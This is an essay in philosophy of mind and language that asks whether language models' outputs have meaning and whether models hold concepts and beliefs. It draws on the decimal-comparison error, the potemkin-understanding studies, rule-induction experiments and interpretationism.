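A model that treats the digits after the point as a whole number will answer that 8.12 is larger than 8.7, and so will a model that reads the numbers as software versions. A hundred more comparisons without units would not separate the two, but the question about planks can, because it gives the lengths in metres. Suppose an interpreter initially thinks the false belief is five times as likely as the version reading. Suppose also that a model with the false belief would pick the 9.9-metre plank 10% of the time, and a model that had read the earlier numbers as versions would pick it 90% of the time. If the model picks that plank, the odds in favour of the version reading rise by a factor of nine, from 1:5 to 9:5.

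A model that had slipped would probably pick the 9.9-metre plank too, but bare comparisons help tell a slip from a version-number reading. A model that means version numbers will keep saying that 8.12 is larger than 8.7, whereas one that slipped will usually get it right. Asking "Did you mean version numbers?" is a poor test because it offers the model an excuse.

The most useful evidence comes from one small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) tested it on the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in several layouts. The model was wrong every time with the labels "Q:" and "A:", and right every time in a plainer layout. Sandoval ran each layout 1,000 times, but the repetitions add little because runs at temperature 0 should be nearly identical. The results for other number pairs are more informative. In the question-and-answer layout, the model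 was also wrong about 10.9 and 10.11, but right about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25.

A general false belief about decimals predicts five mistakes here, as does the version-number reading, but the model made two. This result also counts against a popular explanation of the error. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, points out that 9.11 often reaches a model as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and suggests that the model then compares 11 with 9. If that fully explained the error, the model should also have ranked the number with 12 after the point above the one with 7.

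In 2024, the research group Transluce examined the neurons of the same Llama model and found that those associated with Bible verses and with dates such as 11 September were active when it made the mistake. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons improved its comparisons. These findings help explain the error, but they don't make the answer a true claim about verses. If a number reminds a bookkeeper of her birthday and she gets the sum wrong, she is still talking about the accounts.

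A slip fits the three correct answers better. Slips should also become rarer when the speaker takes more care, and this happens on a similar task. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly in 80.3% of 3,000 attempts without reasoning and in 99.3% with a lot of reasoning. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) gives an example of a very small reasoning model comparing 8.11 with 8.9. The model rewrites 8.9 as 8.90 and gets the answer right.

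A pupil with a false belief might also correct herself when she writes 8.90, because the exercise taught her something. With a model, the interpreter can start a new conversation without the hint and test it on new pairs of numbers. Still, an error that happens every time in one layout is unusual for a slip. It is more like an optical illusion, which keeps fooling people who know about it.

The best evidence for the no-attitude reading is that the answer depends on layout, since "Q:" is no reason to change a belief about decimals. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* recommends describing models without psychological words in any case. It replaces belief with a "B-state", which relates a query to the model's stored information and to an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids suggesting that the model has a human psychology, but someone still has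 to decide whether the query and the output were about decimals or versions. No follow-up question can refute a sceptic who thinks that models never have attitudes, however orderly their answers. The layout test can only show whether the answers have a stable pattern that an attitude could explain.

Leading models no longer make the original mistake. Opper, a software company, asked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 the question about 9.11 and 9.9, and all four answered correctly. The question is famous, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can compare decimals in general. Models now have more trouble with version numbers. *SemVerBench* (2026) tested six frontier models on whether a given software version satisfies a given rule. They applied the simple forms of the rules perfectly but misapplied harder ones in predictable ways. An added instruction corrected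 most of the failures, which suggests the models already had much of the ability they needed.

### When a charitable reading is earned

Always reading answers literally leads to mistakes when words have more than one use. If two programmers are discussing Python releases and one asks a chatbot whether 3.11 is higher than 3.9, "yes" is the right answer, and an examiner who marks it as a mistake about decimals has misunderstood the question. In other cases, the model's answer is wrong. When 16x Eval asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which version was bigger, the model answered 9.9 and explained the arithmetic of decimals. The question contained the word "version", so there is little room to excuse this as a correct answer about decimals.

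Charity has the opposite weakness, because it can explain away any mistake. Three of Llama's five answers in the question-and-answer layout are true if all five are about decimals, and two are true if all five are about versions. So an interpreter who applies one reading to all five and wants as many true answers as possible should choose decimals and accept that the model made two mistakes. But she could make all five true by deciding that the model meant versions when the numbers began with 9 or 10 and decimals otherwise.

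This last reading could not have failed. Five such questions have 2^5 = 32 possible patterns of answers. An interpreter who chooses between decimals and versions separately for each pair, after seeing the answer, can interpret all 32 patterns as true. If she fixes a reading in advance, only one pattern is entirely true. She therefore learns nothing about the model from a perfect score obtained by choosing afterwards.

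This suggests that a charitable reading should meet several conditions before we accept it. The interpreter should state it before she sees the next answers, and it should predict them better than the literal reading does, including in cases where the two disagree. If the reading assumes that the speaker switches between meanings, something in the conversation should explain the switch, such as a mention of software. There should also be a reason why this speaker would use the words this way. And the reading has to be consistent with the rest of what the speaker says. If a model has just explained that it lined up the decimal places, it was not talking about software versions, even if that reading would make its answer true.

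None of this requires more charity towards models than towards people. But with a person, we often already know the reason for an odd use of a word. We may know, for example, that a friend calls every two-masted boat a "yawl" because her family did. With a model, we usually have to ask more questions to find the reason.

Fabrication is a harder case. Models sometimes invent facts, such as a birth year for an obscure poet or a journal article that nobody wrote. Charity could still apply to a model that did this most of the time, because false sentences can be clear. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example "Shakespeare was born in 2023", which is false but intelligible, unlike gibberish. A model that invents an article still puts the author, title and journal in the right places, and it can usually say correctly what an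 author and a journal are. These ordinary truths allow an interpreter to conclude that "journal" means journal.

Fabrication weakens the case that a model has beliefs more than the case that it has concepts. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true. If a model gives an invented birth year for a poet as readily as the real one, its output is poor evidence that it holds anything true about the poet. We can still understand the output, just as we can understand a novel without supposing that the novelist believes it.

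Asking a model the same question repeatedly can help an interpreter judge whether a wrong answer reflects a false belief. If the model gives eleven different birth years in twenty conversations, the interpreter can't credit it with believing any particular one. If it gives the same wrong year eighteen times, it may have a false belief, but wrong answers can also agree for other reasons. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, and in all ten comparisons their wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. Repeating a question may therefore fail to reveal that an answer is a slip or an invention.

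### The objection that no reading is correct

Literal and charitable readings both assume that the answer means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs mean nothing, because words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models don't have such intentions.

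Their case for the first premise starts with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention decides what she said, not the most charitable reading available to her listeners. They extend the point to all language, arguing that any string of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker needs at least an implicit intention to use it according to the conventions of one of them.

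The argument implies that when a model outputs "9.11 is larger than 9.9", there is no fact about whether it meant decimals or version numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that when we read the output as English, we pretend that a competent speaker produced it, and so give it "ersatz" meaning. They accept that this is often useful and that we can learn true things from it. An interpreter who accepted their view could still ask about planks, but only to find out which pretence was most useful.

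The second premise is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true when the word enters the network, but not in later stages of processing. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) cites research on BERT, an earlier language model whose internal representations of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because developers train models to predict tokens, any intentions the models had would be about tokens. Millière and Buckner criticised this kind of inference from training objective to ability. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's better argument is that even distinct internal representations could be interpreted in many ways. But the same is true of patterns of activity in a brain, so they need to explain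 why Sita's brain states have meaning and the model's internal states don't.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue against the first premise. Suppose some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake. His one substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel, so an interpreter who maximised true belief would take "Peano" to refer to Gödel. But on the causal theory of reference that Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, the word refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model also gets its words from texts with that history.

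Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a word's history doesn't settle what a speaker refers to unless the speaker intends to follow it. They borrow an example from Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon", gives it to a pet aardvark, and so is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention may be necessary, but they think it would have to be very minimal, since young children refer to things without any thoughts about linguistic communities. They leave open whether models have it, so their argument removes one objection to the claim that models' outputs have meaning but doesn't prove the claim.

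The causal theory also does little to settle what "9.11" means. The training text contains both decimals and version numbers, so the expression's history includes both uses. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that context can decide such cases. If a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the surrounding sentences will usually show whether the kiwi is a fruit or a bird, and an observer can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the names of other birds. The same test would work for numbers, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "release" and "decimal" in the text that follows.

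Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem, about names with no history. They first defend the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him, even if the machine made it by accident, because the original does. They argue that new sentences can inherit meaning too. A program that replaced the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Barack Obama" would produce a false but meaningful sentence, because it took the words and the structure from meaningful text. Models do something similar on a larger scale. They produce intelligible output from intelligible training text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on it.

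Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model can't be sensitive to intelligibility, because it would learn exactly the same weights from a language with English grammar but completely different meanings. The example doesn't show this, because it changes only what the text means. Speakers of that language would still understand both the text and the model's output.

Inheritance can't explain what a name refers to if the model has just made it up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for the person, and state true facts using only that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be Robespierre. One of the clues, a famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate,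 fits the Abbé Sieyès better, but Sieyès was not executed. A reader who settles on Robespierre is using charity in the ordinary way, by tolerating one doubtful statement because several others are true of him.

The training text presumably never used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so if the name refers to him, the reference must come from somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider four human sources:

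- The people who gave feedback during later training might supply it, but models without that training also seem to produce meaningful text. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that if later training happened to leave a network unchanged, two identical networks would differ in whether their words referred.
- The designers might supply it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends this answer by comparing a chatbot to a thermostat, which can display a true temperature because its makers designed it to. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and that it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text.
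- The user who wrote the prompt might supply it, but the same prompt could have come from a random process, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader might supply it. They think this is the most promising of the four, although it has trouble explaining why marks that the wind leaves in the sand mean nothing when a reader could understand them equally well.

They argue that the simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. If interpretationism is true, the fact that this explains the model's behaviour well is direct evidence that it had the intention. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore become a little more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. The explanation can also be tested. If GPT-4 was using the name for Robespierre, it should say, when asked, that Marion Starlight trained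 as a lawyer and came from Arras, although neither fact is in the description. One conversation is limited evidence, and a fair test would use many invented names and ask follow-up questions whose answers could not be found in the first description.

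## What it takes to have a concept

Even if GPT-4 used "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, it may not have had the concept of a revolution. People also use words for things they know little about. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, just as Luke's text message was about Peano. It is harder to say whether he had the concept of an elm, because philosophers disagree about what a concept is.

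### Three accounts of concepts

If concepts are abilities, someone has the concept of an elm when she can tell elms from other trees and draw conclusions about them, such as that they will lose their leaves in autumn. Putnam could draw such conclusions but could not tell elms from other trees, so he had part of the concept. On this account, behaviour can show that a model has a concept, just as driving shows that someone can drive. Whoever tests the model still has to decide what range of cases the ability must cover and how often the model may fail.

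Another account defines a concept by its inferential role, meaning the grounds for applying it and the conclusions that follow from applying it. This works best for logical words. Someone has the concept "and" if she is prepared to infer "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet", and "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet". It is much less clear which inferences she must accept to have the concept of an elm, since a botanist and a six-year-old may share very few of them. An observer can check whether a model's outputs follow the right inferences, but Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list, would pass that check without inferring anything. So if inferential role depends on how one inner state leads to another, correct conclusions are evidence of that role but don't prove it.

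Concepts may instead be mental representations. The concept of an elm, for example, would be something inside a thinker that stands for elms and forms part of her thoughts about them. The abilities to sort elms and draw inferences about them are then effects of having the concept, and someone who is exhausted or drunk may have the concept but fail to use it. On this account, behaviour can be strong evidence that someone has a concept, but it is never the same thing as having one.

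Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked for such representations with a reverse dictionary, a task in which the model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and supplies the word, "moon". Llama 3 70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one worked example and 89.5% after 24. The researchers then tried to mislead the model with an example that paired the description they were about to ask about with a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the string. As they added correct pairs for other words, it increasingly gave the right word.

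So the model was not just copying the closest match in the prompt. It may still have relied on dictionary entries in its training text, which pair words with very similar descriptions. Xu and colleagues found more direct evidence for representations inside the model, where the pattern of similarities among concepts stayed much the same from one prompt to another.

Philosophers often add two further requirements. The first is that a thinker can recombine concepts freely. Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that someone who can think that the elm is tall and that the dog is ill must also be able to think that the elm is ill and that the dog is tall. The second is that a thinker can use a concept when its object is absent. Elisabeth Camp discusses this as "stimulus-independence" in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009). A frog that registers flies only while one is buzzing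 past does not meet this second requirement.

Language models easily produce new combinations of concepts, such as a jealous dishwasher. It is less clear how to apply the requirement of stimulus-independence to them. A text-only model never has an elm in front of it, so every use it makes of the word "elm" seems to meet the requirement. But a model outputs nothing until it gets a prompt, and most tests name the concept in the prompt. A model would provide better evidence by using a concept that the prompt doesn't name. For example, a user might ask how to find a cheaper supplier for a failing restaurant, and the model might warn about the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent.

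### Why a short exam works for people

Examiners rarely test all these abilities. If a pupil can define a haiku, most teachers will assume she can also recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues try to explain why this inference works for people and when it would work for models.

They treat a concept as a rule for sorting cases. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to the concept, such as poems and attempted definitions. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people could have, and Fₗ is the set that language models could have. A keystone is a minimal set of cases S such that if f belongs to Fₕ and agrees with f* on every case in S, then f = f*.

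Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. Some know that it has lines of five, seven and five syllables, some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and some think any three-line poem counts. A model might have a fourth interpretation, in which only 5-7-5 and 4-4-4 poems are haiku.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
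| Any three-line poem | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model's | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A teacher needs to ask only about the 5-8-5 poem. A person with either of the human misunderstandings would accept it, so any person who rejects it must have the correct interpretation, which makes this poem a keystone. The model also rejects the 5-8-5 poem, but it accepts the 4-4-4 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this combination potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and they call the 4-4-4 poem a potemkin. Exams work for people because people would seriously consider only a handful of the many interpretations that fit a few answers.

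Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests for models if Fₗ = Fₕ. It would also be enough if every wrong interpretation a model could have led to at least one mistake on the keystone, which is a weaker condition. A model that misunderstood haikus in a way that humans don't would then still get a question wrong. But an examiner who doesn't know what Fₗ contains can't check this condition either.

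"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also sets a very high standard for understanding, which a model fails if it gives one wrong answer about one poem. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so the man misapplies the word, but most people would still say that he has a false belief about arthritis, and he couldn't have that belief without the concept. So a potemkin shows that a model's understanding of a concept is imperfect, not that the model lacks the concept.

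### What the potemkin rates measure

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, they report potemkin rates of 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating them and 0.40 for editing them.

The 0.55 is double the error rate, so about 27% of the answers were wrong. A model that guessed would get half of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, and the researchers doubled the rate so that guessing would come out as 1. This is reasonable if a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, because the doubled figure then estimates the share it guessed. The other two rates needed no adjustment, because a model can't produce a Shakespearean sonnet by guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*,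 a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. But it halves all three rates to compensate, and so wrongly gives the failure rate for generating and editing as 20%.

Averaging the seven models' results within each subject, with the doubling removed, gives a less uniform picture.

| Subject | Misclassified | Failed to generate | Failed to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
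| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models did best at recognising examples and by far the worst at producing them. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, misclassified only 9% of the examples but failed 63% of the time when it had to build one. With psychological biases, the models showed the opposite pattern. A model that lacks a concept should struggle with both tasks, so much of this pattern probably comes from the tasks themselves. To generate an example of Pareto optimality (an outcome that no player can improve on without making another worse off), a model had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of such outcomes and no repeated numbers, which takes careful arithmetic as well as the concept.

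For the biases, the models had to judge whether people posting on the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed a particular bias, such as naive cynicism. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of three psychologists, so some of the models' mistakes may be disagreements about borderline cases.

If a concept must recombine freely, however, it is fair to ask a model that has the concept to meet the extra requirements on the generating task. In one literary prompt, the model had to write an example of a technique in a dialogue about friendship, using the word "gravity". But a model can fail by leaving out "gravity", which would tell us nothing about its grasp of the technique.

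Mancoridis and colleagues also tried longer keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. But a model counted as understanding a concept only if it answered ten more questions without a mistake, and even a fairly reliable model will often fail to do that.

### Wrong rules and unstable rules

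A model that keeps misusing a concept may have a stable but mistaken rule, or no stable rule. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often nine models disagreed with their own examples and non-examples. They doubled these disagreement rates too, so GPT-4o's incoherence score of 0.64 means that it contradicted itself 32% of the time, and the average score of 0.22 means 11%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, which means it contradicted itself 52% of the time, about as often as if it had answered at random.

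Results like that are a problem for the framework as well as for the model. If a model offers two words as an example of slant rhyme and then denies that they are an example, it has classified the same string as both 1 and 0. No function f can do that, yet Fₗ is supposed to be a set of such functions. For the least coherent models, it might be better to ask how often they apply the correct rule than which rule they have.

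Other models were coherent and still made mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time but failed 52% of the editing tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins reflect incoherence in how models represent concepts. That conclusion fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but incoherence can't explain most of DeepSeek-R1's failures.

Another procedure did not need human markers. After a model correctly answered a question from a standard benchmark, the researchers had it write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then marked the answers, and the researchers counted the marks that differed from what they expected. On average, 31% of the marks differed, which the researchers doubled to give a rate of 0.62.

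Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the mark is wrong, and the count leaves out cases where the model accepts a wrong answer. In one of their examples, Claude concluded that two people are third cousins if their great-grandfathers were brothers. That is correct, since the two share great-great-grandparents, but Claude then marked it wrong.

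The procedure gives a lower bound on potemkins only if every unexpected mark involves a misunderstanding of the concept, which seems doubtful. Suppose a model tries to introduce an error into an answer but leaves it correct, and then rightly marks it as correct. The procedure counts this as a potemkin, although the model only failed to introduce an error. It also counts slips in arithmetic as potemkins.

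### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues report no human scores on these tasks. To argue that the tasks weren't too hard, they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but selected examples can't show how often people would fail. The LessWrong post points out that students memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them, and many small children can recite the numbers up to ten before they can hand over exactly four bricks. If such people exist, a definition alone is not a keystone even for humans.

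*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) measures the difference between people and models in mathematics. It examines how closely correct answers go together with mastery of the questions' prerequisites. Human learners had mastered all the prerequisites for 81.6% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for the best model. This supports the idea behind potemkins, because a correct answer was a better sign of underlying knowledge when it came from a person. But the learners fell short on nearly a fifth of the questions, which counts against the claim that no human would show such a pattern.

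People would probably fail the potemkin tasks less often than those seven models did, but we don't know by how much. A person who can define a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium might well struggle to construct one in which a player takes the first action with a specified probability.

### Misunderstanding or poor execution

A model that defines a concept and then misapplies it may understand the concept but fail to apply it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) defends this reading. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4 explained how to compare decimals and correctly ranked 9.90 above 9.11 as a demonstration, but could not make such comparisons reliably. The word "comprehension" in the title may be too generous. According to the paper's theory, explaining and executing both come from pattern completion, along separate pathways that don't work together, and a sceptic could say neither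 pathway involves comprehension.

One way to separate the two readings is to give the model the knowledge it might lack. *KLEAR* (2026) did this with Korean questions that required the same knowledge but increasing amounts of application. When the prompt supplied the knowledge, seven of the eight models answered at least 83% of the middle-level questions correctly. At the hardest level, all eight scored between 62.7% and 94.3%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised those scores by 2.9 to 15.3 points. So many of the remaining mistakes were failures to apply knowledge that was in the prompt.

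How strongly a model's failure to apply a concept suggests that it lacks the concept depends on what concepts are. If a concept is a representation, a model could have it but lack the skill to use it in a complicated case. If a concept is an ability to sort things and draw inferences, a model that regularly fails to apply it lacks part of the concept, whatever causes the failures. Even on the ability account, occasional failures matter less than regular ones, since people can have an ability and sometimes fail to use it well, as when a good driver stalls the car.

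### Newer models

More recent systems seem to be much better at applying a definition when they have one. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra on questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning, and found that they rarely had trouble applying the given definition. They went wrong when a contract defined a term in a clause they hadn't seen, answering as if the term had its ordinary meaning. A human reader could easily do the same. The questions were multiple-choice, though, so they are closer to the classification task than to writing a sonnet.

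*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the potemkin study on later models. It tested the consistency of ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. In each test, the model produces something with a certain property and then judges whether its output has that property. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers the new question. Some models rewrote the question successfully but then failed to choose "none of the above".

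They corrected the agreement rate for chance with the formula

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance),

so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On this scale the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. The average incoherence of 0.22 in the 2025 study comes to 0.78 on the same scale, exactly halfway between those two figures. The concepts and prompts were different, so the match is partly luck, but it gives no sign that the newer models were much more consistent. Some of the inconsistency is noise. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs agreed with the most common verdict.

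They also found that consistency can go with being wrong. They measured how often each of the ten models repeated mistakes that models had previously made on medical cases and that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. In their statistical model, an increase of 0.1 in consistency goes with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. But this compares only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept. The result across models also became much weaker when they removed one test, which measures whether a model accepts an answer that it has supported with an incomplete reason.

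In this last test, a model that omits a safety warning from its advice and then approves the advice is consistent but wrong both times. In keystone terms, agreement between the two steps is evidence that the model has some stable interpretation f, but not that f = f*. It may not even be evidence of a stable interpretation, since a model that tends to say yes to everything will also approve its own examples. Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that their tests don't fully separate consistency from this tendency.

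### Learning a rule from examples

The potemkin study used concepts that appear many times in the models' training data, so the models could have memorised the definitions. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) avoided this problem by using invented words in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They also had human results for the same items, from an experiment that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues published in 2016.

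The learner's task is to work out what makes an object "wudsy". The objects vary in size, colour and shape and come in sets of one to five. After labelling each set, the learner sees the correct labels and moves on to the next, until it has seen about 75 objects. Of the 112 rules, 34 combined an object's own features with words like "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". The other 78 also depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object" or "same colour as another object".

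On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time for the simpler rules, compared with 93.2% for people. For the harder rules, it was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for people. Both models and people had to work out the rule and apply it to new objects, so on the ability account this is good evidence that GPT-4 could acquire at least the simpler concepts.

Loo and colleagues then had GPT-4 state the rule before labelling each new set. For the simpler rules, its labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time. This is nearly the opposite of a potemkin and suggests that models of that period could apply a definition well when the features were easy to identify. Colour and shape appear in the prompt as words, whereas syllables and rhymes are harder for a model to pick out from tokens.

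However, the rules GPT-4 stated were often wrong. By the end, its rule sorted the objects exactly as the true rule did in 15 of the 34 simpler cases and none of the 78 harder ones. When the true rule was "blue or small", GPT-4 proposed small triangles and small rectangles, which fitted 70% of the labels it had seen. For the harder rules, it mostly listed combinations of features from earlier positive examples and rarely mentioned relations between objects.

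Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation of the 96.3% is that the stated rules and the labels come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so the rule was in its context when it produced the labels. It could have been following its own written instruction, in which case the result would be little evidence of how it labelled objects in the first experiment, where it didn't state a rule. Its accuracy also fell when it had to state the rule, from 98.7% to 93.4% for the simpler rules, which is some evidence that it had labelled objects differently in the first experiment.

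Piantadosi and colleagues asked their participants to describe what they were doing, and the descriptions were much less specific than the rules they seemed to be using. People can therefore sort well even when they define the rule poorly, which is another reason not to test for concepts by asking for definitions.

Two learners may have different concepts even if they sort every object in an experiment the same way. When the rule was "not a circle", GPT-4 answered "triangle or rectangle". The two rules are equivalent in an experiment with only three shapes, and Loo and colleagues counted the answer as correct. On the inferential account they are different concepts, because only "not a circle" applies to a pentagon. Testing GPT-4 on a pentagon would have shown which rule it was following.

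In a further experiment, Loo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Gemma-7B, on the labels that people had given. On new lists of objects, its probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers. It made mistakes at many of the same points as people, and fitted their answers better than a rival computer model with built-in logical operators. When they trained it on the correct labels instead, its probabilities accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so its similarity to people did not come only from getting the rules right.

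The researchers had to train the model to behave like this, which weakens the case that language models learn concepts in a human way on their own. But when they left 20 of the 112 rules out of the training, the model fitted people's answers to those 20 about as well as when it had trained on all 112. Some of the omitted rules, such as "either a circle or not blue, but not both", rearranged familiar parts, so the result is modest evidence of the free recombination that Evans required.

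### The map user and the mapmaker

Sorting objects by a rule and working out the rule are different abilities, and a model could have one without the other. Wu (2026) makes this distinction precise with an imaginary case in *Map Users and Mapmakers*.

Two systems have the same accurate map of six places. The map records which of the 15 pairs of places have a passage between them. Both systems search the map in the same way, outwards from the starting place one step at a time, so they can find the shortest route between any two places, even if nobody has asked for that route before. They give the same answer to every possible question about the map.

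Both systems then receive reports about a different environment, also with six places. The reports state, for each of the 15 pairs of places, whether a passage connects them. One system records the reports and builds a new map. The other keeps its old map because it has no procedure for making maps. Asking every possible question about the original map could not have revealed this difference.

Wu gives a parallel argument about categories, using devices with four features, each present or absent, which makes 16 possible devices. Two systems start with the rule that a device belongs to the category if it has a trigger and a charge, and both classify all 16 correctly. The rule then changes to one of six possibilities. One system can identify the new rule from six labelled devices and then classify the other ten. The second can't, but it applies the new rule perfectly if someone states it in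 words. So a system that can learn a new concept from a definition may still be unable to learn it from examples.

The system with the fixed map may still have a concept of a route. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, kept most of the vocabulary he already had, and nobody would say that he had lost the concept of a dog. Wu argues that "has the concept" can cover several abilities, and that anyone who uses the phrase about a model should say which of them the evidence supports. These abilities include applying a rule, learning one from a definition or from examples, choosing informative examples, and remembering what one has learned. Wu doesn't claim that having a concept requires being able to learn new ones.

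Wu stipulates that one of the systems in the example can't learn. This would weaken a claim about real models, but the logical point needs only one possible case. Wu accepts that applying concepts well can still be evidence of an ability to learn new ones. If models that do the first usually do the second, then a model that applies concepts well is more likely to be able to learn new ones.

The contract questions show that recent models can apply a meaning when the prompt states it. GPT-4's results with "wudsy" show that it could learn many simple rules from labelled examples. The researchers chose the objects, so the results don't show whether GPT-4 could have chosen which ones to ask about. GPT-4's weights also did not change during the task, so in a new conversation without the examples, it would have had to learn what "wudsy" meant again.

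## What it takes to have a belief

Someone can have a concept without having any particular belief that involves it. An atheist has the concept of a god without believing that one exists, and a botanist who knows what an elm is may have no opinion about whether one grows in the next street. To believe something is to take it to be true, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. He is often wrong about such things, so Alice asks a chatbot, which gives the same answer. Bob presumably believes what he said. Whether the chatbot believes it too depends on what else the chatbot does, which theory of belief is right, and perhaps how the chatbot works inside.

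### Interpretationism

According to interpretationism, to believe something is to be best interpreted as believing it. Davidson held this view, as did the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who put it in terms of prediction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his claim that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

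Beliefs predict behaviour only when combined with desires. If Bob believes that Burundi is to the south, he will drive south only if he wants to go there. An interpreter therefore has to attribute beliefs and desires together, and a chatbot whose outputs served no aim would have no beliefs.

On this view, a system's beliefs depend entirely on its behaviour, including what it would do in situations that never arise. One right answer about Burundi is therefore only evidence of this wider pattern of behaviour.

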